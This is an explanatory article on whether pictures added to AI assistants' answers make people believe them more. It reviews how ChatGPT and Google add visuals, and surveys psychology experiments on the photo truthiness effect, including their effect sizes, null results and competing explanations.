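# Whether pictures added to an AI assistant's answers make people believe them more

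## What illustrated answers are and what their pictures can prove

An illustrated answer is a reply from an AI assistant that contains both text and a picture. The picture may be a photograph, drawing, diagram or chart, and the assistant may have found it on the web or generated it. For most of their history, assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini replied mainly in text, and users who wanted a picture asked for one. The companies changed this in 2025 and 2026, and several assistants now add pictures without being asked.

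Pictures often help, for example by showing where each part of a bicycle goes, which is tedious to explain in words. But people also draw on pictures when they judge whether something is true, and a picture can sway that judgment without proving anything. For example, the claim that the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium is false. Mercury is the only metallic element that is liquid at 25 °C and normal pressure, according to the review *Recent Progress of Liquid Metal-Based Electromagnetic Shielding Materials*, so magnesium would be solid. A photo of an ordinary glass thermometer beside the claim would be on topic and show a silvery thread in a tube, but nobody could tell from it which metal the thread is.

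Psychologists call a picture *nonprobative* if it relates to a claim but gives no evidence for or against it. The *truthiness effect* is the rise in "true" judgments when a claim appears with a nonprobative picture. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, an experimental study of what makes people believe online posts, traces the idea to work by Newman and colleagues. Their participants accepted trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts and peaches belong to the same evolutionary family, more often when a picture of the subject came with them.

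A *probative* picture is one that would be evidence for or against the claim if it were genuine, accurate and correctly labelled. A photo of the thermometer's packaging with the word "mercury" printed on it would count. A fake photo of the packaging is also probative in this sense, even though it is worthless as evidence.

### How assistants come to add pictures

The clearest case is Intelligent UI, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 together with its GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that a reply can now combine text, visuals and interactive elements, such as diagrams, side-by-side comparisons or a working calculator. ChatGPT can choose the format automatically and can still answer in plain text. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT adds visuals when they are useful and that users need no special prompt. Neither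 document explains how the model determines what is useful.

Users have limited control over this. On the web version, they can set "Visual answers" to "Simple" to reduce the visual elements, but OpenAI warns that some may still appear. It is also unclear how many people see these answers. In its October release note, OpenAI promised Intelligent UI to paying subscribers immediately and to free accounts from the following day. But the early December version of its help page still lists an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for free accounts and describes Intelligent UI as a feature of GPT-6.

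Wheatley's *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (2026) describes two examples that OpenAI showed journalists at the launch. When someone asked how to put together a seven-speed bicycle, ChatGPT broke down the design, with a visualization of each main part and a button for learning more about it. When someone else asked for a plan for a lamb roast, it gave pictures of the dishes and a recipe that recalculated the ingredients for a different number of guests. Wheatley reported that ChatGPT builds such answers from a library of components and keeps to text for more basic questions unless the user asks for more. In February, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT With Top Stories & More Visual Knowledge Panels* (2026) had already reported that ChatGPT's replies about people, places, products and ideas were becoming more visual.

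Google had introduced a different method earlier, in November 2025, with its Gemini 3 model. In what Google calls a generative interface, the model writes a whole web page for a single question. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The model receives the user's question with long instructions on planning, style and common errors. It can use tools, including an image generator and web search, and it writes the code for the page. Other programs then repair typical faults before the page reaches the user's browser. At launch, Google offered this as an experiment in the Gemini app, and to paying US subscribers in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Google says that in AI Mode the model chooses a layout to suit the question, with elements such as images, tables and grids, and adds an interactive tool when it detects that one would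 help. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that the results are occasionally inaccurate.

In Google's second step, the user, rather than the system, decides to add a picture, and requests it with a text prompt. Kellett (2026), an engineering director for Search, announced in July in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* that Google would build image generation into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Kellett presents the feature as a help for people who have a specific image in mind that does not exist yet, but it also puts newly made pictures where people look up facts. These pictures are quick and cheap to make. HotHardware's *Google Images Gets Biggest Redesign In 25 Years With New AI Tools* put the time at roughly four seconds for the fast version of Google's image model and the price to developers at about three and a half cents a picture, and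 noted that each one carries SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated material.

9to5Mac reported that Anthropic's assistant Claude now also creates interactive charts, diagrams and other visualizations in its replies.

### Four kinds of picture

The word "picture" is too broad here, because what matters for belief is what a given picture could prove about a given claim. Sorted that way, the pictures in illustrated answers fall roughly into four kinds.

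Some pictures are decoration, such as a band of colour across the top of a recipe or an ornamental border. Decoration provides no evidence for or against any claim in the text, and much of it is unrelated to those claims. Unrelated decoration is not what psychologists call a nonprobative picture, so their findings may not apply to it.

Other pictures just show the subject of the text, such as those of the dishes in OpenAI's lamb roast plan and the thermometer photo. Readers can use them to check almost none of the text's claims about the subject.

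A diagram or chart does more, because it contains the claim. The bicycle breakdown identifies the parts and a bar chart gives the numbers, so either can be wrong. If the picture is accurate, a reader can learn the fact from it without the text.

The last kind of picture is a realistic scene that appears to show the claimed event. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) contains an example, though not from an assistant's answer. It presents a reconstruction, made with AI, of a goal the footballer Pelé scored on 2 August 1959 after lifting the ball over several opponents in a row without letting it touch the ground. No camera filmed the goal. Real footage would be very good evidence about whether the ball touched the ground, but the reconstruction is no evidence of this because its makers had to rely on what people already believed about the goal. Google calls it a reconstruction,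 but without that label a viewer could easily mistake it for a recording.

Here is how each kind might look in an answer containing the false claim about magnesium:

| Kind of picture | In the thermometer answer | What it can prove about the metal |
|---|---|---|
| Decoration | A strip of red and blue shapes above the text | Nothing |
| Picture of the subject | A photo of a glass thermometer | Nothing, beyond the metal's being silvery |
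| Diagram or chart | A cutaway drawing with the bulb labelled "magnesium" | As much as the person or program that wrote the label knew |
| Realistic scene | A photo-like image of a technician filling the tube from a flask marked "magnesium" | A good deal, if a camera recorded it and the flask held what its label says |

A picture can be sorted only in relation to a particular claim. The same thermometer photo is probative for the claim that thermometers have a scale marked on them. A three-paragraph answer may make twenty claims, and a single photo beside it might bear on one. Readers can't easily confine the photo's influence to that claim.

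Whether a picture is authentic depends on more than whether a camera took it. *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, an analysis of false and misleading content about COVID-19, found that visuals explicitly served as evidence in 52% of the items. The most common method, used in 35% of all the items, was to describe a real, unaltered image or video as something it was not. Manipulated images and video made up about 10%. People chose and spread this material, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an assistant will mislabel a picture. But they show that a genuine photo can mislead when the words attached to it are wrong, and an assistant that finds a photo by web search still has to supply those words.

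### When a picture only repeats the text

Diagrams and realistic scenes are the kinds of picture that can prove something, but when an assistant generates them, they are also the kinds most likely to mislead readers about how much evidence there is. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer, magnesium, in its text. It then repeats the mistake in its request to an image generator or its code for a diagram. The result is a clean cutaway drawing with an arrow pointing to the bulb and the word "magnesium". The reader sees what look like two sources in agreement, although the drawing only repeats the text's error.

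Probability theory makes the point exact. A picture supports a claim to the extent that the picture is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Write V for the picture, C for the claim being true, and T for the text that the reader has already seen. The weight of the picture as additional evidence is then the ratio

P(V | T, C) / P(V | T, not C).

A ratio above 1 should raise the reader's confidence, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it alone. A generator that works only from the text will draw the same arrow and the same label whatever thermometers really contain, so its ratio is 1. Say that a reader, having read the text, gives the claim a 70% chance of being true, and then mistakes the drawing for independent support with a ratio of 3. The odds go from 7:3 to 21:3, and the reader's confidence climbs to 87.5%. It should have stayed at 70%. (The figures are invented;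 the size of the real effect is a matter for experiments.)

The ratio differs from 1 for some of what an assistant generates. If the model looks up a table of measurements and plots it, the chart gives information that the text may not contain, and deserves as much trust as the data and the plotting. An interactive simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, one of Google's own examples for AI Mode, computes its result from equations, so it could in principle contradict the paragraph above it. A diagram can also expose a mistake that a vague sentence would hide, because it has to show each part in a particular place. A cyclist may notice at a glance that the chain runs over the wrong wheel, but the diagram gives readers who know nothing about bicycles no reason to believe it.

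To an ordinary reader, these cases look alike on the screen. Google's system can both search for images and generate them, so an archive photograph and a picture made seconds ago can appear on the same page. The full research paper, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues' *Generative UI* (2026), includes a sample page on the history of timekeeping, from Egyptian obelisks and water clocks to atomic clocks, with generated images beside the text for each era. This is probably harmless for showing the general idea of a water clock. But a reader who wanted to know how a particular Egyptian clock was built would see a generated image that might not match the real one, where a museum's website would have shown a photo of the object.

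### Believing more and believing rightly

Two questions about illustrated answers are easily confused: whether a picture makes people believe the answer more, and whether it makes their belief a worse match for the answer's accuracy. This match is called *calibration*. People are well calibrated towards a source if they believe its claims about as often as the claims are right, or if they are about as sure of its claims as its record of accuracy warrants.

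Pictures that make people believe an assistant more do not necessarily do harm. If an assistant gets 90 claims in 100 right and its users believe 80 of them, pictures that raise this to 85 bring belief closer to the number that are right. If the assistant gets only 70 right, the same rise widens the gap from 10 claims to 15. In these examples, whether the pictures do harm depends on how reliable the assistant is and how much its users trusted it to begin with.

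Users can also believe the right number of claims but the wrong ones. Users of the first assistant could believe 90 claims in 100 and still have accepted all ten false ones and rejected ten true ones. So it also matters which claims the pictures make more believable. The thermometer photo fits the true claim about mercury just as well as the false one about magnesium. If it raises belief in both, some readers will believe the true claim for a bad reason and others will believe the false one. A probative photo should raise belief in the true claim and lower it in the false one, and in that case a large effect on belief would be desirable.

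Leviathan and colleagues report that raters strongly preferred Google's generated pages to ordinary text replies. That preference doesn't answer either question, because someone can prefer a page without believing it more, or believe it more without being better at spotting its mistakes.

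## Measuring the effect of a related photo

Psychologists measure belief directly, rather than through preferences. They show participants a series of claims, some with a photo and some without, and count how often participants answer "true". Most of these experiments follow the procedure that Newman, Garry and colleagues used in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012).

### The standard experiment

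The claims have to be hard enough that participants will mostly be guessing. Researchers first test trivia statements on a separate group and keep those that 40–60% of people judge correctly, which is close to chance. Each claim also needs a nonprobative photo of its subject, such as a giraffe for the claim that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump.

Each participant judges every claim in the set, half of them with photos and half without. This is a *within-subjects design*, meaning that every person sees every condition. Some people answer "true" far more readily than others, and comparing each person's answers with and without photos cancels out that difference. The researchers also rotate the photos, so that a claim shown with its photo to one group appears alone for another. Otherwise, more "true" answers for the claims with photos might only mean that those claims were more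 plausible.

Newman and colleagues asked participants to respond within three seconds. They told them that some claims would come with a photo, but gave no advice on how to use it.

The experiment is sensitive to the effect of photos because participants know little about the claims, have little time to think, and see photos with some claims but not others. It is better suited to showing that photos can sway belief than to measuring how much they usually do.

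### Response bias and discrimination

The overall share of "true" answers can rise for two quite different reasons. Photos might help people recognise true claims, or they might make people readier to accept any claim at all. To separate the two, researchers count true and false claims separately. Let H be the share of true claims that people call true, and F the share of false claims that they call true. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate what people can tell apart from how they tend to answer, then gives two measures:

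c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. *Response bias*, c, is a person's lean towards one answer, and a negative c means a lean towards "true". *Discrimination*, d′, measures how well the person tells true claims from false ones, independently of that lean. Someone who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0.

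Suppose that, without photos, people call 60% of the true claims and 48% of the false claims true. Then z(.60) is 0.253 and z(.48) is −0.050. Adding them, halving the result and changing the sign gives a c of about −0.10, and subtracting one from the other gives a d′ of about 0.30. Now suppose that photos raise both shares by four percentage points. (All these figures are invented.)

| | H | F | c | d′ |
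|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without photos | .60 | .48 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| With photos | .64 | .52 | −0.20 | 0.31 |

With photos, people's bias towards answering "true" doubles, but their ability to tell true claims from false ones hardly changes. If half the claims are true, people judge 56% of them correctly with or without photos, because the photos increase acceptance of true and false claims equally.

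Real data can look much like this. *Stable Truthiness Effect Across the Lifespan* (Derksen, Giroux and colleagues, 2021) tested 414 people aged 3 to 87, some at a science centre in Vancouver and the rest in a university laboratory. Each person judged 12 or 16 claims about plants and animals. One claim was that peas are the oldest known vegetable on Earth. The false version said potatoes, and the photo showed whichever vegetable the claim named. People called 57% of claims true with a photo and 52% without. Photos raised the share from 56% to 62% for true claims and from 48% to 53% for false ones. With these group averages, the formulas give a c of about −0.05 without photos and −0.19 with them, and a d′ of 0.20 without photos and 0.23 with them.

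Derksen and colleagues found no significant difference between the photos' effects on true and false claims, so the small rise in d′ is not evidence that the photos helped. Their Bayesian analysis, which can also weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, favoured models without such a difference by about eleven to one. The photo effect did not vary significantly with age either, but the researchers left people over 65 out of that comparison because they had too few.

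A visitor to the science centre saw only three true claims with photos, which makes it hard to calculate d′ for individuals. A child who called all three true would have an H of 1, for which z is infinite. Researchers avoid this by moving extreme shares slightly towards the middle, but an individual's d′ is still very rough when it is based on three or four claims.

### The first experiments

In Experiment 1A, Newman and colleagues showed 92 psychology students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half fairly familiar and half obscure. Half of the celebrities were alive. The photos showed them at work. John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, was shown at a podium with microphones, for example. One group of students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for every name, and another group judged "This famous person is dead".

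Photos made students more likely to believe the claim they were judging, whether it was "alive" or "dead", and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. If the students had treated a photo of someone at work as weak evidence that the person was alive, photos would have raised belief in "alive" and lowered belief in "dead". Experiment 1B, with 48 students in Canada and a new set of 84 names, had the same outcome.

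Experiment 3 tested 70 students on trivia claims, and photos again shifted c towards "true". The students leaned towards "true" even without photos, and the photos pushed them further. In the celebrity experiments, by contrast, photos might only have brought people who leaned towards "false" back to neutral.

Newman and colleagues reported these effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in c associated with the photos once the other factors in the design are set aside. It was .05 in Experiment 1A, .19 in Experiment 1B and .09 in Experiment 3. Later work mostly uses Cohen's d, an average difference divided by a standard deviation. In a within-subjects experiment, that standard deviation is usually calculated from people's individual differences between the two conditions. Converted to that scale, the three results are roughly 0.23, 0.47 and 0.31, and the result from Derksen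 and colleagues is 0.20. By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

In all three of these early experiments, the effect was significant for obscure names or difficult claims, but not for familiar names or easy claims, which 80–100% of people get right. Newman and colleagues also tested whether the effect differed between the two kinds of item, and found a significant difference only in Experiment 1B. The results therefore don't establish that photos matter only when people know little, because one result can reach significance and another narrowly miss it without the two really differing.

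Fenn and colleagues tested whether a photo's effect on belief lasts in *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013). Participants judged trivia claims, half of them with photos. For example, the claim that the Mona Lisa has no eyebrows came with a photo of a person looking at the painting from a distance. Participants judged the same claims again 48 hours later, without any photos. They still answered "true" more often for claims that had originally come with a photo, by about the same margin.

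Another possible explanation is that people remembered their answers from the first session and repeated them. To rule this out, researchers would have to show the photos first and ask for a true/false judgment only afterwards.

### Six preregistered experiments

*The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Victoria in Canada, reports six experiments that did so, and they are also the most detailed evidence on the size of the effect. Lindsay, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, supervised the thesis, and a colleague, Kaitlyn Fallow, ran the first three experiments. The researchers preregistered all six, putting their plans on record before collecting data, which leaves much less room for picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

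Each experiment compared two groups. One judged 56 trivia claims, half of them with photos, in the standard procedure. In most of the experiments, the other group first read the claims with or without photos, spent some minutes on an unrelated task and then judged them without photos. King-Nyberg expected the delay to strengthen the effect, on the theory that people partly discount a photo's influence while looking at it. The delay made no significant difference in any of the six experiments. When King-Nyberg pooled five of them, with 81,424 judgments, the effect was slightly larger in the delayed procedure. Photos raised the odds of a "true" answer by 30% there, compared with 17% in the standard procedure.

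The delayed group gave no true/false answers until after the photos had disappeared, yet it still showed an effect of d = 0.27 in the first three experiments. A photo can therefore influence a judgment made minutes later, even when people have no earlier answer to repeat. It is still unknown whether the same holds after two days.

The standard procedure consistently produced small effects. The first three experiments together gave an effect size (d) of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.29. Experiment 4, which was run in a supervised computer room instead of online, gave 0.24. In Experiment 6, people called 54% of claims true without a photo and 58% with one, a difference of one claim in every 25 (d = 0.22).

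Experiment 5 found no significant effect. In its standard condition, 138 people saw the same materials as in Experiment 4, and d was 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.27. King-Nyberg attributes this to chance. In simulations based on the earlier experiments, a 90% chance of detecting the effect required 255 people, and 138 people gave less than a 70% chance. This explanation is plausible, and the interval includes 0.2. But King-Nyberg left Experiment 5 out when pooling the results, which gave a d of 0.21 for the standard procedure. Including it, with each result weighted by its precision, lowers d to about 0.19. This doesn't change the conclusion, but leaving out the only experiment that found no significant effect tends to make the estimate too high.

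The choice of claims matters more. For the first experiments, the researchers picked claims that had performed well in earlier studies, and most of the later experiments used the same set. The estimate of 0.2 therefore applies to favourable material, and a random selection of claims and photos might well produce a smaller effect. The estimate also comes from people who saw some claims with photos and some without. According to King-Nyberg's review of earlier work, the effect did not appear when each person saw only one kind.

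The value of d also depends on the length of the test, which matters when comparing studies. In Experiment 6, an effect of four percentage points came to 0.22 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of each person's difference between claims with and without photos was about 18 points. Much of that variation is chance, because even if people guessed at 28 claims with photos and 28 without, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. A longer test would reduce this noise and produce a larger d from the same four points. Percentage points are more useful for judging an assistant.

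In Experiments 1 and 2, the survey software could not assign photos to claims separately for each person, so the researchers divided the claims into two fixed sets and rotated which set had photos. In Experiment 1, the size of the photo effect depended on which set had them. The researchers rebalanced the sets for Experiment 3. From Experiment 4 onwards, they used a computer program to make a new random assignment for every participant, which is the safer method.

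### Differences between claims

The effect averaged four points but varied considerably between claims. King-Nyberg looked at each of the 56 claims separately and found that most were believed more often with a photo, some hardly changed and some were believed less often. In the standard procedure, 12 claims drew fewer "true" answers with a photo than without, including the claims that Alberto Fujimori was president of Peru and that a sea urchin's mouth is on its top. The effect of a photo had no obvious relation to whether the claim was true.

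With 56 claims, a few reversals would occur by chance. King-Nyberg's statistical model allows for this by estimating how much the photo effect truly varies from claim to claim. On the model's log-odds scale, the average effect in the standard procedure was 0.16 and the standard deviation across claims was 0.23. For claims that about half of people believe, these are roughly four and six percentage points. If the effects follow a bell curve, a photo would lower belief in about a quarter of the claims and raise it by ten points or more in about one in six.

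Identifying those claims is much harder. The share of people who believed a given claim was very stable from one experiment to the next, with an agreement score of .82, where 1 would be perfect. The effect of a photo on belief in a given claim was much less stable, with a score of .28. A single experiment of this size is therefore a poor guide to how a particular photo will affect belief in a particular claim, even if it gives a fair idea of the average effect.

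King-Nyberg also removed the five claims with the strongest reversals, and d in the standard procedure rose from 0.21 to 0.28. This step was exploratory, and the higher figure deserves little weight as an estimate, because dropping the least favourable claims after seeing the results would raise d even if the differences between claims were entirely due to chance.

The gap between claims with and without a photo also shrank, from six percentage points to two, as people took longer to answer. Drawing on four of the experiments, King-Nyberg estimated how likely people were to answer "true" after various lengths of time. After two seconds the figures were 73% with a photo and 67% without. After five seconds they were 63% and 59%, and after ten seconds 56% and 54%. These figures don't show that readers can protect themselves by slowing down, because nobody assigned people to answer fast or slowly.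 People may take longer over claims they find odd, and looking at a photo itself takes time. The effect appeared even though the instructions in these experiments did not press for speed, so it does not depend on a three-second limit.

### Photos compared with repetition

The largest effect in King-Nyberg's thesis came from the procedure rather than the photos. People in the delayed procedure read each claim twice, once in the first phase and again when they judged it, and they were much more likely to call claims true. In Experiment 4, they judged 73% of claims true, compared with 56% in the standard procedure. Across the first three experiments, the effect size for this difference was d = 1.13.

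Experiment 5 helps to identify the cause. The delayed group saw only photos in the first phase and first read the claims when judging them. It answered "true" 56% of the time, against 54% for the standard group, a difference that was not significant. Waiting and doing puzzles in between evidently did not make people more credulous, so reading the claims beforehand probably did.

Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*, the tendency to rate a statement as truer when encountering it again. A d of 1.13 is unusually large for this effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, the estimated effect was 0.37, on a scale very close to that of d.

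The study design may explain part of the gap. The usual repetition experiment shows each person a mix of repeated and new statements, whereas King-Nyberg compared one group that had seen every claim before with another that had seen none. The thesis also calculates its two values of d differently. It divides the repetition effect by the variation between people, and the photo effect by how much that effect varied from person to person. Repetition added about 17 or 18 percentage points, and photos added about four.

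### Experiments that found no effect

Two independent groups have looked for the effect in ordinary statements and not found it. In *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words* (Pulm, Gast and Rummel, 2024), 98 people judged trivia statements online, with or without a nonprobative photo, and were tested again after 48 hours. The truthiness effect did not appear in either session. The experiment was also designed to study corrections, so the researchers told participants whether some of the statements were true, sometimes with a photo. Participants had therefore learned some of the answers by the second session, which makes it an imperfect repeat of the work by Fenn and colleagues.

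In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, 87 students at the University of Oslo rated 60 statements about education, health, politics and similar subjects on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Pictures made no difference to the ratings, either in this experiment or in the follow-ups that tested them. Repetition and the credibility of the source both had strong effects. These materials are closer to what people read online than facts about sea urchins are, so the result matters for anyone who wants to apply the photo experiments to assistants.

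Both samples were too small to settle the matter. In a within-subjects experiment with n people, the test statistic will on average be about d√n, and it has to exceed roughly 2 to count as significant. With 98 people and a true d of 0.2, d√n is 1.98, so the experiment would miss the effect about half the time. It would have had a good chance of finding an effect of 0.3, the size that Newman and colleagues obtained with trivia. Pulm and colleagues' result is fair evidence against an effect as large as the early ones, but only weak evidence against a d of 0.2. The Oslo researchers planned for at least 60 people in each experiment, to detect effects about twice as large as the ones photos usually have.

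The same calculation works for the experiments that found an effect. The last column below gives the chance that each would have reached significance if the true d were 0.2.

| Experiment | People | Observed d | Chance of detecting d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues, Experiment 1A | 92 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Newman and colleagues, Experiment 1B | 48 | 0.47 | 27% |
| Newman and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 70 | 0.31 | 38% |
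| Derksen and colleagues, both samples | 414 | 0.20 | 98% |
| King-Nyberg, Experiments 1–3, standard procedure | 503 | 0.20 | Over 99% |
| King-Nyberg, Experiment 4, standard procedure | 103 | 0.24 | 52% |
| King-Nyberg, Experiment 5, standard procedure | 138 | 0.11 | 65% |
| King-Nyberg, Experiment 6, standard procedure | 143 | 0.22 | 66% |
| Pulm and colleagues | 98 | Not significant | 50% |

A researcher needs about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. Few of the individual experiments come near that number. With samples this size, some experiments should detect a small, real effect and others should miss it, so the failures alone do not show that the effect is absent.

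A third null result comes from *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, in which Bogart, Loftus and colleagues added nonprobative photos to a misinformation experiment. In such experiments, people witness an event, later receive misleading details about it, and often report those details as part of what they saw. The misleading details had their usual effect, but the photos did not increase "true" responses. The team included Garry and Newman, who had helped discover the truthiness effect, and it described the result as a boundary condition, a limit on where that effect applies. That may be right, because people in a misinformation experiment can consult their own memories, unlike people guessing about trivia. However, the result appeared in a brief conference summary without a sample size, so low power could explain it equally well.

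### Publication bias and the missing meta-analysis

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals favour significant results, so that nonsignificant results go unreported and the average published effect is too large. The bias is worst in small studies, because with few participants a small effect reaches significance only if the study overestimates it.

The early photo experiments show some signs of this. If the true d had been 0.2 in each of the three experiments by Newman and colleagues listed above, the chance of all three being significant would have been only about one in twenty. The effect may really have been larger under their conditions, with a three-second limit and, in the celebrity experiments, 40 or more photos for each person. Or perhaps they were lucky, or other experiments went unpublished. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

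Preregistered studies are a better guide because researchers commit to them publicly before knowing the results, and they still find an effect. Derksen and colleagues preregistered their science-centre sample of 251 people, in which photos raised the share of "true" answers from 52% to 56%, a d of about 0.16. Their laboratory sample, which they had not preregistered, gave a d of about 0.29, although the difference between the two samples was not significant. King-Nyberg's standard procedure gave about 0.2. It would take a great many unpublished studies that found no effect to explain these results away.

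King-Nyberg reported in 2025 that nobody had done a formal meta-analysis of the photo effect, which would collect every study that could be found, published or not, and estimate how much bias there is. In a review of selected studies, King-Nyberg put the typical d at about 0.20 and warned that publication bias might have inflated it. An earlier mini meta-analysis by Newman's group gave 0.23, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. The large meta-analysis that Ye and colleagues published in 2026 covers repetition rather than photos. Its search terms include "repetition" and "prior exposure" but nothing about photos or pictures.

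In the supplement by Ye and colleagues, the effect of repetition is 0.57 before the correction for small studies and 0.37 after it, a drop of about a third. If the photo literature were biased to the same degree, Newman's 0.23 would fall to about 0.15. The 0.16 from the science centre is close to that, but it comes from a single sample, and the two literatures may differ. An evaluator planning a new experiment would still be wise to recruit about 350 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.15.

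## Predicting when a photo will raise belief, do nothing or lower it

An average effect of four percentage points is of little use for predicting how a particular photo will affect belief in a particular claim. It helps to know why photos affect belief even when they prove nothing. Psychologists have proposed three explanations: the photo makes the claim easier to think about, people search the photo for support, or people trust photographs. All three fit the results of the standard experiment, but they predict different results when the photo is unrelated to the claim, when every claim has a photo, or when the photo shows the wrong half of a comparison.

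### Three explanations

*Processing fluency* is the felt ease of understanding or imagining something. Suppose someone sees a photo of a thermometer next to the claim that the liquid metal inside a thermometer is magnesium. The photo brings related images to mind, such as a silvery thread in a glass tube or a school laboratory, which make the claim easier to picture. The reader feels this ease but doesn't trace it to the photo. Familiar, coherent and popular claims also tend to be easy to think about, so the reader takes the ease as a sign that the claim is true.

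In most versions of this explanation, people respond to how easy a claim is to think about only when that differs from what they expected. A photo should then raise belief most when the subject is hard to imagine, and have little effect when people can already picture it. A photo that makes a claim harder to think about should lower belief.

Another possibility is that people search the photo for details that fit the claim. They may start by assuming that the claim is true and not go on to consider why it might be false. Details that people wrongly take as support are called *pseudoevidence*. In a pilot session described in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015), a participant who was thinking aloud looked at a photo of macadamia nuts and agreed that they were in the same evolutionary family as peaches "because they kind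 of look like peaches". This kind of search needs a photo related to the claim, because a picture of a lizard has little in it that could seem to support a claim about thermometers.

People might also trust a photo without finding any support for the claim in it. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, in *When photos backfire* (2021), call this the illusion-of-evidence account and give several reasons it might be right. Most photos record real events, and people have long used them as proof of what happened. People also expect others to show them only what is relevant, so they may assume that a photo beside a claim is meant to support it. If the account is right, any related photo should raise belief, whichever part of the claim it shows.

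More than one of these explanations may be right. Fluency and searching are especially hard to separate, because a photo that calls up thoughts easily also provides material for a search. But the predictions differ in several cases:

| Case | Processing fluency | Search for pseudoevidence | Trust in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related photos with some claims only | Raise belief | Raise belief | Raise belief |
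| Related photos with every claim | Little or no effect | Raise belief | Raise belief |
| Unrelated photos | Lower belief | No effect | No effect, or lower belief |
| Photo of something easy to picture | Little or no effect | Raises belief | Raises belief |
| Photo of the thing that the subject is compared with | Lowers belief | Raises belief | Raises belief |

### Eight experiments in three designs

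In their 2015 paper, Newman and colleagues varied both the photos and what each person could compare them with. The claims were difficult trivia, as in the earlier work. For the unrelated photos, they put a trash can beside the claim about macadamia nuts, a bicycle beside one about cactuses and a pig beside one about shoelaces.

In Experiments 1 to 3, 628 people in the United States each judged 24 difficult claims online, eight with a related photo, eight with an unrelated photo and eight with none. In Experiments 5 and 6, 381 people each judged 32 difficult claims, half with photos and half without. Some people saw only related photos and the others saw only unrelated ones. In Experiments 7 and 8, 602 people each judged the same 32 claims, with either a related photo with every claim, an unrelated photo with every claim or no photos at all.

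The table shows how far photos shifted response bias compared with no photo, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means a shift towards "true", which reverses the usual sign of c. A shift of 0.10 changes the share of "true" answers by at most about four percentage points.

| What each person saw | Experiments | Related photos | Unrelated photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related photos, unrelated photos and plain claims | 1–3 | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
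| One kind of photo, and plain claims | 5–6 | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| One condition only | 7–8 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |

Related photos raised belief by about the same amount in both designs that included plain claims. The result was similar in Experiment 4, a laboratory version of the first design, in which 65 students at a British university rated 87 false claims on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 9 ("definitely true"). The average rating was 5.25 with a related photo, 5.11 with an unrelated photo and 5.06 with none.

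The results for unrelated photos are harder to interpret. In Experiments 5 and 6, these photos reduced "true" judgments. Newman and colleagues call this "falsiness", which gives the *falsiness effect* its name. The fluency explanation predicts this fall, because a picture of a pig makes it harder to think about shoelaces, while the explanation based on a search for pseudoevidence doesn't. But fluency also predicts a fall in Experiments 1 to 4, where unrelated photos made no difference.

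Newman and colleagues suggest that people who see some related photos come to expect a connection and look for one even in the unrelated photos. For example, someone might notice that a lizard is long and thin, like a thermometer. This would make the unrelated photos less disruptive, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They have better evidence that people didn't just ignore the unrelated photos. In Experiment 4, people took roughly 0.3 seconds longer to answer when there was a photo, whether or not it was related.

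The evidence for the falsiness effect is not very strong. The effect was just significant in Experiment 5 (p = .04) and just missed significance in Experiment 6 (p = .06). The difference between the pooled estimates of 0.00 and −0.10 is only about twice its standard error, so there may be less to explain than there seems.

### Why plain claims may be needed

The effect disappeared in Experiments 7 and 8. This result matters most for anyone applying this research, because an assistant may illustrate nearly every answer or only a few.

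The fluency explanation is that people who judge a series of claims come to expect a certain level of ease in thinking about each one. If half the claims have no photo, a claim with a related photo feels easier than expected, and people take the difference as a sign that it is true. If every claim has a related photo, people get used to that level of ease, and no claim feels easier than expected.

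If this explanation is right, photos should also have more influence when they are rare. Nettles, Venegas and colleagues (2018) reported this result in *Less Is More*, a psychology conference presentation. Their published abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so the evidence is encouraging but slight.

Rarity would also matter if people pay attention to whatever differs between claims, such as whether they have photos. When every claim has a photo, people may turn to other differences, such as whether they have heard of the subject. Newman and colleagues raise this possibility and acknowledge that their experiments can't rule it out. Which explanation is right hardly matters in practice, because under either one photos would have less influence when every claim has one.

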